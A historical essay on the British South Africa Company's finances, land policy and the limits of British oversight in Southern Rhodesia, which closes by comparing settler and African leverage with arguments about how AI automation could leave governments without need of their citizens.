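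Many of Coghlan's original supporters were disappointed. His ministry rarely showed farmers much sympathy, and John McChlery resented its failure to amend the Gold Belt title. Civil servants, traders and men who had hoped for office also became discontented. Coghlan died in 1927. The opposition Progressive Party won 30% of the vote in 1928, and the Rhodesian Party did not survive the 1933 election.

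The Company did not always get what it wanted. It sought to grant exclusive prospecting rights over large areas, as it was doing in Northern Rhodesia, but had promised to get the government's consent first. Small miners on the Gold Belt objected. One concession went ahead in a region where nobody expected to find much, but the Company abandoned another in a possibly rich area because the government would not agree. The old business interests had friends in the assembly, but ministers still had to consider the white miners who could vote them out.

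### The Company as an owner

The Company's shareholders did far better once it stopped governing. The Company declared its first dividend in June 1924, and its share price doubled in the year after its rule ended, according to *From Defensive to Transformative Business Diplomacy*. The London financial press was optimistic about the Company, partly because it was "no longer hampered by administrative duties". Drummond Chaplin, its last Administrator, stayed on as its resident director in Africa until he died in 1933.

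The Company's relations with the settlers improved too. Ethel Tawse Jollie, once one of its leading opponents, wrote the historical essay in the 1936 souvenir. The Company's president introduced her as independent and impartial, though the essay mostly defends the Company's record.

Some of the Company's property did badly. Cattle prices fell after 1922, South Africa refused animals under 800 pounds, and foot-and-mouth disease later stopped the trade temporarily. In 1926 the Company transferred its two remaining big ranches to a separate corporation, in which it kept just over a third of the shares. The Company's citrus estates were still not profitable ten years later.

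The mineral rights were the Company's most important asset. The quarrel over prospecting in Southern Rhodesia led some settlers to question whether the Company owned the rights, and there were proposals to test its title in court. The Company refused to sell. The depression then cut its income. The price of copper fell from £75 to £29 a ton between 1929 and 1933, the railways could not meet the interest on their debentures, and in 1932 the shareholders received no dividend for the first time since the 1923 settlement.

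The colony bought the mineral rights for £2 million, a price that Hansard (1933) confirms. Tawse Jollie's essay for the British South Africa Company dates the purchase to 1932 in one place and to 1 April 1933 in another. The later date is more likely, because an MP was still asking about the terms in July 1933. The colony seems to have bought at a good time, since the gold price was rising sharply and the Company no longer had a share of the mines' output. The Company needed the cash and used it to resume dividends and expand in Northern Rhodesia.

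The Company's mineral rights in Northern Rhodesia turned out to be worth much more. It had given mining companies exclusive rights to explore blocks of land in return for promises to spend fixed sums on the search. The mining companies found enormous copper deposits near the Congo border, in what became known as the Copperbelt. The Company ran no mines there itself but collected a royalty on the minerals others extracted.

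By 1946 people in Northern Rhodesia were demanding that the mineral royalties stay in the territory, as an MP pointed out in Hansard (1946). The 1949 agreement, printed in Hansard, gave the territory's government 20% of the Company's net mineral revenue. The Company would keep the rest until 1 October 1986, then hand over its mineral rights free of charge. Until then the territory would put no special tax on royalties, and Britain undertook to bind any later government to these terms as far as possible.

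Estimates of the Company's royalty income differ. In April 1964 Fenner Brockway, a Labour MP, put it at £10 million a year and called it robbery, according to Hansard (1964). That autumn Time's *Relic of Empire* reported royalties of $18 million (about £6.4 million at the exchange rate then) out of net earnings of $22 million. Brockway may have counted the money before tax and the government's 20% were deducted. Time also reported that the Company had expected up to $740 million (£264 million) more by 1986.

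Northern Rhodesia was about to become independent as Zambia, and its new leaders argued that the Company had tricked Lewanika and other chiefs. Brockway said that even Sir Roy Welensky, a white politician who had taken part in the 1949 talks, had described the original deals as cheating. The territory's government set out its case that September in *The British South Africa Company's Claims to Mineral Royalties in Northern Rhodesia* (1964). On 23 October, the day before independence, the Company gave up the rights for £4 million, less than one year's royalties. Britain and Zambia each paid half, and Hansard (1964) describes the payments as *ex gratia*, meaning that neither accepted a legal duty to pay.

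The African Economic History Network's *Regulatory Capture in the British Empire* argues that the Company used its political influence to make the British government accept dubious claims to land and minerals. The northern royalties support this argument, since the Company collected them for four decades under concessions that no court had examined.

Southern Rhodesia bought the railways in 1947. They went to a public body, and the governments of Southern Rhodesia (75%), Northern Rhodesia (20%) and Bechuanaland (5%) agreed to guarantee its debts, according to Hansard (1947). The colony paid £3.15 million for the Rhodesia Railways Trust, through which the Company controlled the lines, according to Griffin's *Development of the Rhodesia Railways* (1953). Paying off the railways' debentures brought the total cost to about £24 million.

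Smuts's 1922 offer was about £3.1 million higher than the 1923 settlement, but it included the railways. The Company and the Trust's other shareholders kept the railways and received about that difference for the Trust 24 years after the settlement, in pounds that bought less, along with any dividends in the meantime. By this rough comparison, the Company probably lost little, if anything, on the railways when the settlers rejected Union. It gained a great deal from Northern Rhodesia's copper, but would have done so under Smuts's offer too.

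### The Land Apportionment Act of 1930

The Company's departure left the settlers in control of the land outside the African reserves. Africans still had a legal right to buy it, dating from the Order in Council of 1898, though the Company had been unwilling to sell to them. In 1925 a commission under Sir Morris Carter recommended separate areas for each race. Many white farmers wanted to stop African purchases. Other whites argued that Africans would lose even more land unless the law set some aside for them, and some Africans accepted the plan because they hoped it would make land easier to buy.

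The assembly passed the Land Apportionment Act in 1930. It divided the country roughly as follows:

| Use | Million acres | Share of the country |
|---|---|---|
| White ownership | 49 | 51% |
| African reserves | 21 | 22% |
| Areas where Africans could buy farms | 7.5 | 8% |
| Unassigned land and forest | 18.5 | 19% |

There were about 50,000 whites and 1,081,000 Africans, so the white area came to about 980 acres per white person and the two African areas together came to about 26 acres per African.

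White land generally had better soil and more rain, though much of it lay unused. Africans who lived there had to give up their claims to it, and many moved to the reserves. The farms Africans could buy were next to the reserves, often a long way from services and sometimes without water. Towns were in the white area, so African workers could usually only rent homes in townships on the outskirts. Within twenty years the reserves were overcrowded and their soil was deteriorating.

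### Votes without seats

Africans had little chance of changing the act through the assembly, because very few ever qualified to vote. The Labour MP Sir Frank Soskice told the Commons that only 6,000 Africans were qualified in July 1961, when the colony held a referendum on a new constitution (Hansard, 1961). By then the African population was more than three million, and no African had a seat in the assembly.

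Voters approved the constitution in the referendum by about 40,000 votes to 20,000. The National Democratic Party, which spoke for African nationalists, held its own vote, and its supporters decisively rejected the proposals.

### Did London's veto protect Africans?

The British government never used its power to cancel the colony's laws, as MPs heard in June 1961 (Hansard, 1961).

Ministers at first presented the absence of cancelled laws as proof that the safeguard worked. In January 1952 John Foster, the junior minister for Commonwealth relations, said that Southern Rhodesia always consulted London before introducing laws that treated Africans differently. He said this achieved the safeguard's purpose, so cancellation had never been necessary (Hansard, 1952). Another minister, Allan Noble, added in 1956 that such laws contained a clause suspending them until the monarch approved, so the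 Governor did not have to reserve them (Hansard, 1956).

Consulting London could have restrained the colony's ministers if they dropped or softened proposals to avoid a public refusal. But they would also have consulted London if it approved everything they wanted, so consultation alone is not evidence of restraint. Brockway asked in 1957 which bills had changed substantially after these discussions, and the minister replied that what was said in them was confidential (Hansard, 1957).

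By 1961 ministers were describing the powers as weak. Bernard Braine, who introduced the bill for the new constitution, said they were negative, had never been used and were "known to have been difficult to use". He conceded that they might have deterred worse laws. Another supporter of the constitution, in the parliamentary debate *Southern Rhodesia*, called the country "virtually independent since 1923". Both men were defending a plan to give up the powers, so they had a reason to play down the powers' value. Foster had an equally obvious reason to say in 1952 that the powers worked.

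The Land Apportionment Act is the best test of Britain's veto, because it discriminated openly and needed London's approval. The British government approved it in 1931. Its amendments to the constitution's sections on Africans in those years were probably meant to make room for the act. Whites still received half the country, whatever the two governments discussed beforehand. The veto did not stop the most important law, though it may have improved the details of some laws or kept others from being drafted.

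One good reason to think the powers had some effect is that Southern Rhodesia's prime minister, Sir Edgar Whitehead, was prepared to make concessions to be rid of them, even if he wanted full self-government mainly for status. Duncan Sandys, the Commonwealth Secretary, told him that Britain would give up the powers only if the colony widened the franchise and substantially increased African representation (Hansard, 1961).

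The constitution protected the Company's property in a similar way. *Rhodesia and Her 4 Discriminatory Constitutions* lists the Company's remaining rights among the matters on which Britain could veto laws. In 1933 the colony bought the Company's minerals for £2 million rather than confiscating them. The reservation that the Crown removed the following year was probably the one that had protected them. Africans lost their right to buy land throughout the colony and instead received a right to buy within 8% of it.

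### From the 1922 vote to 1965

The 1961 constitution promised Africans at least 15 of the 65 seats in the assembly and included a Declaration of Rights that the courts could enforce. The declaration did not apply to existing laws, so the Land Apportionment Act remained in force. On 11 November 1965 Ian Smith's white government, unwilling to accept Britain's conditions on progress towards majority rule, illegally declared independence. The next day British ministers told the Commons that they needed new powers to respond, because the 1961 constitution let the Crown amend little beyond the provisions on the Governor (Hansard, 1965). Britain imposed sanctions but did not use force. African nationalists fought a guerrilla war through the 1970s. A conference in London agreed a settlement in 1979, and the country became independent as Zimbabwe under majority rule in April 1980.

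There is a good case that the 1922 vote made the 1965 declaration of independence possible. The vote led to a government with its own ministers, civil service and police, and the settlers' assembly defined the electorate that chose it. From the start, the Crown could amend only 12 of the constitution's 64 sections, as Braine explained in Hansard. By 1961 Britain also accepted a convention that Parliament would not change the colony's constitution without the colonial government's agreement. Smith took over a state that had run its internal affairs for 42 years. *Southern Rhodesia and responsible government* calls the grant of 1923 perhaps one of the most extraordinary acts of the British government in the twentieth century.

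Northern Rhodesia is a partial comparison. The Colonial Office governed it after 1924, and it became independent under an African government a year before Smith's declaration. But it had at most about 2,000 white residents in 1916, so its settlers would have found it harder to hold power alone even with a constitution like Southern Rhodesia's.

The comparison also leaves out that voters could choose only between responsible government and union with South Africa, not direct British rule. Under Union, Southern Rhodesia would have become a province of South Africa, where white minority rule lasted until 1994. There would have been no Rhodesian declaration of independence in 1965, but Africans might have waited 14 years longer for majority rule. Britain's decision in 1921 to offer only two forms of white government therefore mattered more to Africans than the settlers' choice between the two.

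## What gave the settlers leverage, and what if a ruler did not need residents?

Southern Rhodesia's white voters were a small minority, yet the Company, the British government and Smuts all bargained with them. They had leverage partly because the Company needed settlers, for example to buy land and pay taxes. The rest of their leverage came from courts and ministers in London who could overrule the Company.

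### What the settlers could give or withhold

The Company wanted settlers above all as customers for its land. Machingaidze quotes the directors as expecting money spent on development to come back through population growth as well as direct profits. The Company offered newcomers assisted sea passages and free rail travel, and between January 1908 and July 1912 it settled 2,849 people on about 5.2 million acres. In 1913 Lord Winchester, a director, complained that the Company's mining subsidiary had spent £20,000 without any definite result. He thought improving ten farms would have paid better, because each settler also brought in customs duty and railway revenue.

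The Company's need for land buyers gave the settlers more influence than their seats in the Legislative Council suggest, and helped to bring them cheap land, free expert advice and the Land Bank. It explains the end of Company rule less well, because it also gave the Company a reason to go on governing, since the Company expected to profit as land prices rose. The land ruling of 1918 ended that hope, and within five years the settlers had self-government.

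Refusing to pay taxes worked at least once, when the farmers' tax strike of 1912 made the Administrator give way on one tax. But paying taxes did not guarantee influence, since Africans also supplied a large share of public revenue and had no representative.

Skilled work gave the settlers only limited leverage. White clerks, artisans and railwaymen kept the government, mines and trains running, but they did not end Company rule by striking. In the 1922 referendum, both sides promised to protect these workers' pensions because the workers had votes. The Rand strike that year had shown that a government ready to use troops could defeat skilled workers.

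Seats in the Legislative Council gave the settlers leverage because London had agreed to take the Council's votes into account. Under the Supplemental Charter of 1915, a majority of the Council could ask for responsible government, and in 1920 it did. The Crown could still refuse, and Milner delayed.

The settlers' access to a higher court also depended on London. In 1908 the British government turned down their request for a land ruling, and it acted only when the charter's first 25 years were ending. The judges gave the land to the Crown, but their ruling did more than any settler protest to make the Company want to leave.

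Sympathy in London is the hardest source of the settlers' leverage to measure. Buxton's encouragement and his committee's report clearly helped Coghlan, and Churchill appointed that committee before he came to favour Union. Ministers were also willing to believe that about 34,000 white people could govern a country of nearly a million, and they never considered giving the same power to the majority.

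### Africans, whose labour everyone needed

Africans were needed more than the settlers were but had less political power, so being needed was not enough to give people power. Machingaidze quotes an official description of African labour as "the basis of the economic fabric". For about the first 25 years of Company rule, the mines relied largely on African farmers for food. Africans also paid customs duty on what they bought. In 1918 the acting head of customs calculated that the duty on a foreign blanket was a quarter of its cost abroad, and he thought the public did not realise how valuable African customers were to the revenue.

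Farm workers received little of this value. At the end of Company rule they earned between ten shillings and £1 a month in cash, plus rations worth about 7s. 6d.

Employers needed African labour so badly that they wanted laws to make it hard to withhold. The hut tax forced people to find cash, and pass laws controlled their movements. According to a historian whom Machingaidze cites, farmers in the early years relied on the whip to make the people living on their land work. After 1908, tenants signed agreements to work for several months, usually three, to stay on land where their ancestors had lived. In 1907 many Africans in Matabeleland were moving to the reserves rather than sign such contracts, so they still had some choice. In 1920 London approved a cut in the reserves, which made it harder to move there.

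Officials also tried to keep Africans from becoming independent producers. Herbert Taylor, the Chief Native Commissioner, wrote in 1918 that an African should train as "a useful auxiliary" rather than a competitor to white people. The Land Bank lent only to people of European descent.

The government's response to the farmers' two protests of 1911 and 1912 shows the difference in leverage between settlers and Africans. It withdrew a tax for labour recruitment when farmers refused to pay it, and put pressure on chiefs to supply workers when farmers complained of a shortage. The farmers had votes, a national organisation and newspapers that reported their meetings. Africans who resisted faced a government that had put down the risings of 1896–7 by force.

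Those African risings did change British policy. The threat to the Company's charter led Rhodes to propose elected seats for the white settlers, which helped them gain their first representatives. Employers had a strong interest in keeping Africans in the country and at work, but this gave them no reason to share power.

### Northern Rhodesia, where the settlers were weak

In Northern Rhodesia, by contrast, settlers had only an Advisory Council, which could not make laws. In February 1922 they voted 1,417 to 310 against amalgamation with Southern Rhodesia, although Drummond Chaplin, the Administrator of both territories, supported it. Most preferred Crown colony status with a legislature, which the Advisory Council formally requested in July 1923.

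They got most of what they wanted. The Crown took over on 1 April 1924, with Herbert Stanley, Buxton's former Imperial Secretary, as the first Governor. But every member of the new Legislative Council was appointed until the first election in 1926.

The settlers' votes did not end Company rule in the north. The Company no longer wanted to pay for the administration there, and the southern settlers did not want to pay for it either. Hansard records the minister's assurance in July 1923 that Southern Rhodesia's draft constitution would not make it responsible for the north's costs. Since neither the Company nor the settlers wanted to pay, the Crown was the only practical successor.

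Africans in the north had even less say. The chiefs of Barotseland, some of whom had signed the original concession, disputed the Company's reading of it and wanted to put their case to the Colonial Secretary. An MP asked whether they could use the Barotse people's own fund to travel to London. According to Hansard (1923), the minister knew of their objections but did not think a visit "would be of advantage".

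The Company could therefore lose its government even where settlers had little leverage. The two territories are not fully independent tests, because Britain settled the Company's claims in both at once. If the southern settlers had been weaker, the northern settlement might have come later or on other terms. But even without those settlers, the Company would have run deficits and the Crown would have had power over the charter. The southern settlers' leverage mattered most in deciding who replaced the Company. An elected white government took over in the south, and the Colonial Office took over in the north.

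### A ruler with no need of workers or taxpayers

The Company needed both settlers and Africans, though it treated them very differently. Writers on artificial intelligence have begun to ask what would happen to people under a government that needed neither their work nor their taxes. If AI systems and robots did nearly all the work in a territory and produced nearly all its revenue, the settlers' sources of leverage would not all disappear at once.

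| Source of leverage | What it did for the settlers | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | A refusal to pay defeated the labour tax in 1912 | Very little, because the ruler could tax or own the machines |
| Land purchases | Brought cheap land and loans while the Company hoped to profit from land | Some influence for residents with savings, though owners of machines could outbid them |
| Skilled work | Gave both sides in 1922 a reason to court civil servants and railwaymen | Very little, since machines would also do the work of clerks and police |
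| Seats and votes | Let the Council ask for responsible government | The legal right, but the ruler would lose less by ignoring or changing it |
| A higher court | Ended the Company's hope of owning the land | A real check if the judges were independent and somebody enforced their decisions |
| Sympathy in London | Produced a favourable committee and a draft constitution | A real check if the outside government still answered to its own people |

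Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine set out the economic side of this problem in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. They observe that governments and companies invest in people partly because they get something back. Schools produce workers who pay more tax, and a firm that needs skilled staff has to pay them well. If AI could do the same work more cheaply, this return would vanish. Governments would earn their money from a few AI companies, much as some oil states earn theirs from a few wells, and would have less reason to pay for schools, roads or welfare. Drago and Laine think oil states are the milder case, because those states still need some people to run the industry and know the oil will run out.

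*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to the state as a whole. It argues that elections are only the visible part of what makes governments serve their citizens. Governments also depend on people to pay taxes willingly, staff offices and enforce the law. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government that badly mistreats the population they come from risks a coup or a revolt that nobody will put down. An automated force would remove that risk, and better surveillance could stop protests before they grew. This would not require a plot, because each government would have ordinary reasons to automate, such as lower costs and competition with rivals.

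Historical research gives this argument some support. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews explanations of why rulers agreed to share power. One is that they needed large armies of willing men, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around the time of major wars. Rulers also had to fund those wars, and people who paid higher taxes demanded votes. Industry later made educated workers more valuable, which increased their bargaining power. In Southern Rhodesia, the men who fought for the Company in 1893 received the most generous land titles, a small example of reward for military service.

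Von Knebel's review concentrated on cases in which rulers began or helped the change and set revolutions aside, which makes the rulers' own needs more likely to look decisive. The African experience under the Company is also a problem for the simplest version of the theory, because a government that depends heavily on people can respond by coercing them. Dependence gives people bargaining power only if they can act together to withhold what the government needs and survive its response.

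The Rhodesian evidence does not make automation look safer, because African workers had little power even though employers depended on them. People a ruler did not need at all would be in an even weaker position unless a law or outside authority protected them.

### What oil states show

Governments that live on oil revenue are the nearest real example of rulers who do not need much tax from their people. Economists and political scientists call these countries rentier states because they live on rents, which are payments for a resource rather than for work. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the idea to a 1970 essay by Hossein Mahdavy on Iran. Mahdavy observed that a government with large foreign payments for oil could expand without taxing its citizens, buy off some of its critics and coerce others. Later writers summed this up as "no representation without taxation".

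Research with improved figures on government revenue supports the theory. It has found that oil wealth makes countries less democratic over the long term, mainly by changing where governments get their money. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* examines the reverse process in 36 countries whose production peaked between 1960 and 2019 and then fell for at least ten years. If governments do become more democratic as the oil runs down, this fits the idea that they need their citizens again.

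But the pattern is far from universal. Smith and Waldner find that Latin America's oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, while those in the Middle East have stayed autocratic. They argue that the political curse of oil is overwhelmingly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They think the apparent curse even there partly reflects which small states survived to be counted, and they find no evidence of a curse when they correct for this. In some places oil may even have helped new democracies last.

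Institutions that existed before oil was found may explain some of the difference. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries between 1935 and 2014 and found initial evidence of a curse when they did not account for earlier institutions that promote democracy. Norway is the usual example of a country that was already a stable democracy when it found oil. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objects to comparing Norway with the Congo, because the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to studies of a hundred countries.

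Oil governments also differ greatly in the welfare they provide. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that earned about the same from resources per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI, is therefore wrong to describe most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers spend on welfare when they fear a revolt, so rulers would have less reason to spend if machines could prevent one.

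Swenson and Schmoll (2026) chose Guyana for *Ballots over Barrels* because the resource curse ought to appear there. ExxonMobil found huge offshore deposits in 2015, and oil now provides over 37% of government revenue. Guyana's democracy was fragile, and it weakened further. The government lost a vote of confidence in December 2018, delayed the election for more than a year, and then refused for five months to accept its election defeat.

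Swenson and Schmoll interviewed 11 politicians, officials, diplomats and other observers, most of whom thought oil was not the main cause of the problem. Guyana's two big parties draw their support from different ethnic groups, and the party with the most votes takes the presidency and most of the power. A former Auditor General thought the problem would have been the same without oil. The government had also not used the oil money to build a large security force. Spending on the police grew more slowly than the budget, and the share of workers in public jobs barely rose, from 22% in late 2017 to 23% in early 2021.

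Guyana began producing oil only at the end of 2019, so this is early evidence about an effect that may take decades. Oil states are also an imperfect test of the argument about AI, because they still need soldiers, officials and at least some workers, while full automation would remove those needs too. If oil money has only weak effects, this may be because it replaces taxes and little else.

### Would everyone lose power?

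Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), accepts that states could lose their reason to look after citizens whose labour had no value, but expects power to pass to a small number of officials, executives and owners of capital rather than away from people altogether. Wages would disappear, but people would still own shares and land, and governments could tax any income that went to AI systems. The few people who controlled the leading states and companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and honest AI advisers would warn them if they were losing it. Davidson roughly guesses that a world in which AI does what its makers intend and all humans still lose power is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

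This is a strong reply to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it offers much less to people in the settlers' position and almost nothing to those in the Africans' position, because neither group owned the Company. Davidson agrees that income from capital would go mainly to a small minority.

Ownership would also depend on the state more than wages do. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends needs a government to keep enforcing her rights to them. The settlers' farms were safe in 1918 because the judges treated the Company as the Crown's agent in selling the land.

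*How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses a proposal for AI-run legal entities called A-corps, which could come to control much of the economy. In response to the worry that this would disempower humans, it argues that governments could redistribute the profits and that humans would "retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes would remain effective. In Southern Rhodesia, the voters' roll had no formal racial bar but gave Africans almost no influence.

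*Position* proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies use to measure how much their systems process, and argues that governments should pass it before they lose the incentive to do so. The timing makes sense, since a government that still needs its voters is more likely to promise them a share. Yet the tax would make the government depend on AI for its income. Kulveit and colleagues warn of this problem with redistribution in general, because a state that pays its citizens, rather than being paid by them, gains economic power over them.

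Davidson thinks people can leave much of this until the problems are clearer, because gradual change gives them time to respond and AI could help. That depends on who still has power then. The reader who commented on *The Intelligence Curse* says the scenario seems to assume that AI will become able to do every job and then stop advancing, without becoming dangerous in other ways. If AI went further, how a human government treats its residents might not be the most urgent question.

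### Próspera, a privately run zone

A few private companies still govern territory, though on a much smaller scale than the British South Africa Company. One of the best-known examples is Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán. An American-backed company set it up under a 2013 law that let special zones write many of their own rules.

Its charter provides for a council of nine. The company appoints four members and the other five are elected, but decisions need a two-thirds majority, or six votes, so the elected members cannot pass anything without at least one of the company's appointees. Similarly, Southern Rhodesia's elected members could not tax the Company's land without the Administrator's agreement, even with a majority.

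People join Próspera by signing a contract, and they can leave it for the rest of Honduras. Leaving is much easier for them than it was for most Africans under Company rule. The possibility that residents will leave puts pressure on the company that runs Próspera, as long as it wants them and their fees. If most of its income came from investors or automated businesses, it would lose little money when unhappy residents left.

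Honduras can end the zone's powers, but the attempt has been slow and expensive. Its Congress voted to repeal the law in April 2022, and its Supreme Court held in September 2024 that such zones were unconstitutional. The zone's company argued that Honduras had guaranteed its legal position for 50 years, and claimed nearly $11 billion through international arbitration. The 1889 charter gave the Crown a much clearer right to end the British South Africa Company's rule, but Britain still paid the Company £3.75 million.

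### What could replace residents' leverage

An expiry date on a ruler's powers does not depend on how useful the residents are. In Southern Rhodesia it forced the British government to consider the Company's future in 1914, which led to the land case and the Supplemental Charter. But clause 33 only permitted the Crown to act on that date, and the Crown let the date pass. An automatic end to the ruler's powers would be stronger. Somebody would still have to take over the police and the treasury, though, and a ruler with an automated security force might refuse to hand them over.

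Outside courts can protect people who have nothing to bargain with. In Guyana the Caribbean Court of Justice gave the decisive ruling against the government in 2020, and the government left office. It was also under pressure from Britain, Canada, neighbouring countries and the United States, which imposed travel bans. Going to court also costs money, and judges have prejudices of their own, as the Africans' failed case before the Privy Council showed.

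A superior state can enforce expiry dates and court rulings, but it has its own interests. Britain wanted the Company to govern cheaply, later wanted the settlers to join the Union, and after 1923 never used its power to cancel Southern Rhodesia's laws. Residents of a private zone would be safer under a state that still depended on its own citizens. If that state no longer needed its citizens because of AI, or earned a large share of the zone's profits, it would have less reason to step in. A national government that had automated its own economy and army would have no superior state to enforce limits on it.

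The last possibility is to give people rights that do not depend on what they contribute, such as a vote, a guaranteed income or a share in the machines. Most democracies already let people vote whether or not they work or pay income tax. Such rights would protect people who have none of the other sources of leverage. But governments write the rules that are supposed to bind them. Guyana set up a fund in 2019 to limit how much oil money politicians could spend. A new government rewrote the law two years later and raised the limits sharply in 2024. Swenson and Schmoll cite a warning that such funds "may work only when they are not needed". Southern Rhodesia's assembly similarly took away Africans' right to buy land throughout the colony in 1930.
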